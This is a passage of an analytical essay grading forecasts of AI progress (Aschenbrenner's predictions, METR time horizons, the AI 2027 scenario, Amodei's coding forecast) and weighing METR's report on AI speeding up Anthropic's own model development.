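The reader who graded Aschenbrenner's predictions concluded that the data broadly supported him. That is fair for investment and early revenue, but some of the other grades were generous. AI's share of production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was less than half of what he expected, yet the reader counted this prediction as a success. The electricity figure included 7 to 9 gigawatts of capacity that companies had only contracted for or were still building. Without that capacity, AI used about 4 or 5 gigawatts, or roughly 1% of the country's electricity.

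There was less public data on the models themselves. Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used in training to grow by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from GPT-4 onward. The reader put xAI's Grok 3 about 0.4 OOMs above that line and Claude Opus 4 about 0.24 OOMs below it, though the Claude estimate was close to a guess. Nobody outside OpenAI could estimate how much computing power went into training its reasoning models.

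For algorithms, the reader multiplied the savings that researchers had claimed for new training methods. The result was a factor of 3.5 to 10 since GPT-4, which the reader converted to 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But the conversion used an age of 15 months for GPT-4, which was actually 27 months old. The corrected range is about 0.25 to 0.45 OOMs a year, below Aschenbrenner's half an OOM. Even this may be too high, because few methods with large claimed savings are ever used in a big training run.

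The hardware forecasts looked better by late 2026. Aschenbrenner had expected about $500 billion of AI investment that year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, those four companies alone planned to spend $725 billion, though again not all of it on AI. He had also expected a training cluster that drew one gigawatt. In September, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 as the largest data center in operation, at about 0.95 gigawatts. The shortfall of 2025 had almost disappeared, although a data center's capacity isn't the same as the size of one training run.

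Aschenbrenner expected a leading company's AI revenue to double every six months and reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annual run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, citing a single unnamed source. If that figure is right, Anthropic was four or five months behind his schedule.

These were good forecasts, and they weren't obvious at the time. *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), by a member of a group that read the whole essay to assess its predictions, recalls that financial analysts in June 2024 thought Nvidia's share price had just about peaked. But Aschenbrenner also relied on companies' investment plans and San Francisco rumor, so his success partly shows the value of knowing what companies intend to do. Companies can also make a spending forecast come true by choosing to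 spend the money, which isn't possible with a forecast of an automated researcher.

### His forecasts of what AI would do

His forecasts of AI's abilities are harder to grade because he stated them less precisely. He wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. *Retrospective Book Review* judges this absolutely true of homework and exams but unclear for anything else. It also rates AI as at least plausibly on track to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2026. Its author doubts that AI workers able to take over whole remote jobs will arrive by 2027 or 2028, but adds that this gut feeling has been wrong many times in recent years.

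By November 2026 AI had become an excellent research assistant. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to the combined help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and one said Codex had found key insights.

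This falls well short of a system that could fully automate Aschenbrenner's job, but his deadline is still a year away. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, only three months after that deadline. His forecast no longer looks eccentric, although a company's target is weak evidence that the company will meet it.

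*Retrospective Book Review* raises the question of what would count as a successful forecast. GPT-4.5, a much larger model of the older kind, was a disappointment, while reasoning models improved enormously. If AI reaches the level Aschenbrenner predicted by the end of 2027, but almost entirely through unhobbling, he would deserve credit for the forecast, since he expected unhobbling to matter. But he left unhobbling out of his graph because he couldn't measure it in OOMs, so the result wouldn't show that counting OOMs is a good way to predict ability.

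### Forecasts that were too low

The clearest test of a straight-line forecast comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who used one to argue against short timelines. In late 2025 he extended METR's trend and projected a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success, and 3 hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had matched or passed both figures by May. Greenblatt had cited the trend as his main reason for giving only a 6% chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027. The trend underestimated progress on time horizons, but powerful AI may well not arrive by then, as he expected.

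On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative and raised her end-of-year guess to over 100 hours, which is more than METR's original tasks can measure.

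Many experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert forecast is substantially too low. The median expert forecast for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mostly not physical. That standard is demanding, so a forecaster could underestimate benchmark progress and still be roughly right about the date.

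The trendline failed too, although people often cite such errors as victories for it. METR's seven-month doubling time implied a horizon of about 3.3 hours in February 2026, but the actual figure was 12 hours. If the horizon had missed by the same factor in the other direction, it would have been about 55 minutes, and people would have said that the trend had broken.

Epoch AI tested the same thing more formally by checking how well several curves predicted results left out of the fit. A single straight line was no longer the best description of the three measures that had sped up.

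An upward break favors earlier dates for AGI, but it also weakens the slogan's case for trusting the line even when people can't explain it. Reasoning models changed the slope for reasons that weren't visible on the graph. If an unexpected change in methods can make progress faster than the trend, running out of such changes could make it slower.

### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters who added their own assumptions about acceleration have tended to err the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate it later raised to about 75%. Either figure is respectable for such a detailed scenario, but at 65%, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take 37 months, and at 75% it would take 32.

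How accurate *AI 2027* looks so far depends on the measure. Zvi considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, because AI is speeding up research more than the scenario projected for this point. Naam finds that the research tasks AI completes in practice are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario projected. Both can be right, because an unreliable AI can still speed up research as an assistant.

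Amodei made one of the few forecasts with an early deadline. In 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September, and essentially all of it by about March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast had probably failed, although the details were complicated. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. Eight months after the September deadline, the share was therefore very high but perhaps still below 90% at the company where one would expect it to be highest.

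The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster people work. In 2025, when AI was already writing a large share of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%.

Anthropic's larger forecast was that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. To allow an earlier check, Greenblatt worked backward from a system finished in March 2027 and listed the milestones AI should reach first. By September 2026, AI should have completed most engineering tasks at an AI company that would take a competent engineer many months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Greenblatt proposed calling the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do the work he lists by the start of July 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. But unless Anthropic's unreleased models are far better than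 OpenAI's at real work, progress is well behind Greenblatt's timeline.

Schrittwieser's forecast has been more accurate. In September 2025, he predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. They did so by February at a 50% success rate on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview reached only about four hours, so whether the forecast came true depends on the success rate required, which he didn't specify in advance.

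Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus pushed back their median date for "weakly general AI" between 2025 and mid-2026, even though METR's time horizons were growing faster than before during much of that period. In late July 2026, the median was August 2028. The question requires one system to pass a particular set of tests, including the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, so the later date may partly reflect doubts that anyone will build and test such a system. Still, the change shows that many people who follow AI closely didn't see the steeper trend as a reason to expect this kind of generality sooner.

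### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's report of November 5 persuaded many people that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

If AI's help accounts for roughly 80% of a doubling in pace, as METR estimated, then without that help the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them.

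The researchers had unusual access. By Zvi's account, they saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and figures for the company's use of AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 staff. They found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more, and they weren't confident in it.

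Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, are important to the result. Zvi notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in speed. An earlier estimate of the speed-up on Anthropic's index, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was about 1.7. Adding the newer models raised it to 1.9 and made a one-time jump less plausible, but outsiders can't test those models.

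Most forecasters hadn't expected a speed-up this large. Zvi reports that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt had argued in 2025 that AI could make engineers considerably faster without changing the overall pace of progress much, so he saw no reason to expect progress far above the trend. The forecasters who did best predicted that AI would speed up its own development, as *AI 2027* did. They relied on a theory about causes, and someone who trusted only the old trendline would have missed the change.

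Some of them have since extended the new, faster trend. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo now says that the "intelligence explosion" will apparently happen in 2027 after all. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Todd had been more cautious earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he warned that Mythos was a single data point and that Anthropic might have achieved it through an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute. METR's evidence partly addresses that warning, but the faster trend is only about a year old, so it is a poor guide to the year after next.

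### How skeptics answered METR

Many critics objected that they couldn't check the evidence because Anthropic had redacted the most important parts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Commercial sensitivity may be a good reason for the redactions, but readers still have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

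METR has some claim to that trust. It doesn't accept payment from AI companies, and it has criticized Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. However, Mother Jones reports that one of the November report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

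Another reply is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by learning what its rivals already know, so its index may rise faster even if the best AI improves at the same rate as before. Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures. OpenAI's results fit his view. According to figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, its progress since August 2025 has been only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the field since late 2024, although the two rates come from different versions of the index.

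If AI were already doubling the pace of research everywhere, OpenAI should have seen more than this. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or its unreleased models are further ahead. But the difference between the two companies is a good reason not to treat METR's figure as a measure of AI progress in general.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a third explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions a similar objection from other skeptics, who pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

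This can be true even though METR ruled out training compute as the cause, because a company also spends money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and that spending can grow faster while training compute grows at its usual rate. The two explanations also overlap, since an economist would count running AI agents as spending on an input, and METR would count the result as help from AI. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, up 62% from September.

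Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how much it costs to speed up research with AI. If the extra cost is small, each improvement can help produce the next, and progress may keep accelerating. If a company has to spend ever more on agents, the speed-up will last only as long as the company can afford the increases. METR's public report doesn't contain enough information to tell which is the case.

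### What a good record can prove

A record of successful forecasts is less impressive when people choose the trend after it has held. Suppose 64 people each believe in a different trend, and each trend has an even chance of surviving any two-year period. After six years, about eight of them will have been right three times in a row. They may sincerely think they have learned to trust the trendlines, and the others will have stopped talking about theirs. Each surviving trend still has only an even chance of lasting another two years.

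AI's trendlines probably have better prospects than that, because people can name some of their causes. But using Aschenbrenner's "few hundred people" as evidence has the same problem. He identifies them partly by their having been right, and he leaves out people who trusted other lines and were wrong. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* mentions a joke chart from The Economist that extrapolated the number of blades on a razor to predict when the 14-bladed razor would arrive, a line that nobody cites as a reason to trust trendlines.

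Advocates have also changed which line they cite. In 2024 they cited effective compute. After GPT-4.5 disappointed people, METR's time horizon became more popular, and when METR's tasks became too easy, they turned to Anthropic's index and the share of research that Claude leads. Each change had sensible reasons, but someone who can always switch to a line that is still rising never has to admit that the trend has ended.

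There have also been few independent tests. Greenblatt's forecast, Cotra's January forecast and METR's seven-month trend all turned out too low because of the same two Anthropic models, which appeared within a few months of each other, so the three misses count as roughly one surprise.

Forecasts of AGI itself have provided even less evidence. Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, and he supposes that Anthropic meant about 50%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favors Greenblatt's forecast by

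(1 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 1.9

or slightly less than two to one. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen either, a skeptic who had said 1% gains almost nothing on her, because 0.99/0.90 is only 1.1. A year without AGI is about what both of them expected. If AGI did arrive, of course, the advocates would gain a great deal at once.

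Most of the forecasts that have resolved so far concern benchmarks, spending or hardware, and people who extended those trends often did better than people who expected them to stop. Forecasts about whether a model with a month-long time horizon can replace a researcher can't be checked yet, and even a perfect record of predicting time horizons would not be a record on that question.

### The skeptics' record

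Skeptics have made some bad forecasts. Models passed the ceiling of the Wharton researchers' sigmoid within months. Wyeth has written that he appears to have been wrong. *Retrospective Book Review* admits that its author thought of language models as mere imitators of text for an "embarrassingly long time", almost until ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Iron Makes Iron* criticizes the fear of self-improving AI but grants that the people who hold it have been right about a lot so far.

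A fair comparison counts the advocates' failed forecasts as well as their successful ones. Advocates remember the skeptics who said deep learning had hit a wall, but have less reason to remember those who doubted a particular date and were right. A skeptic who said in early 2025 that AI wouldn't write 90% of code by September has a better record on that point than Amodei.

In the spring of 2025, Marcus and Ernest Davis ridiculed a claim on social media that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take a person more than an hour. A rough curve through OpenAI's figures for March 2026 gives a success rate of about 46% on research tasks of exactly one hour, and less on longer ones. By October, the rate for one-hour tasks had risen to about 63%. The claim had probably failed when the 12 months were up, but AI came much closer than their mockery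 suggested. Marcus and Davis gave no date or success rate of their own, so it is hard to give them much credit.

A skeptic can also say that AI lacks real understanding and then, when it passes a proposed test, say that the test didn't measure understanding. Sometimes the skeptic is right about the test, just as advocates are often right about the flaws of a benchmark they abandon. But skeptics who repeatedly dismiss tests after AI passes them should become somewhat less confident in their view, especially if they expected AI to fail those tests.

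Naam took more of a risk in September 2026, when he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could well be doing the same. If capabilities keep accelerating in 2027 without a matching rise in spending and staff, his estimate was probably too pessimistic. If they slow down when spending does, the people who extrapolated from Anthropic's last 12 months will have wrongly assumed that the most recent change would last, a mistake they usually attribute to skeptics.
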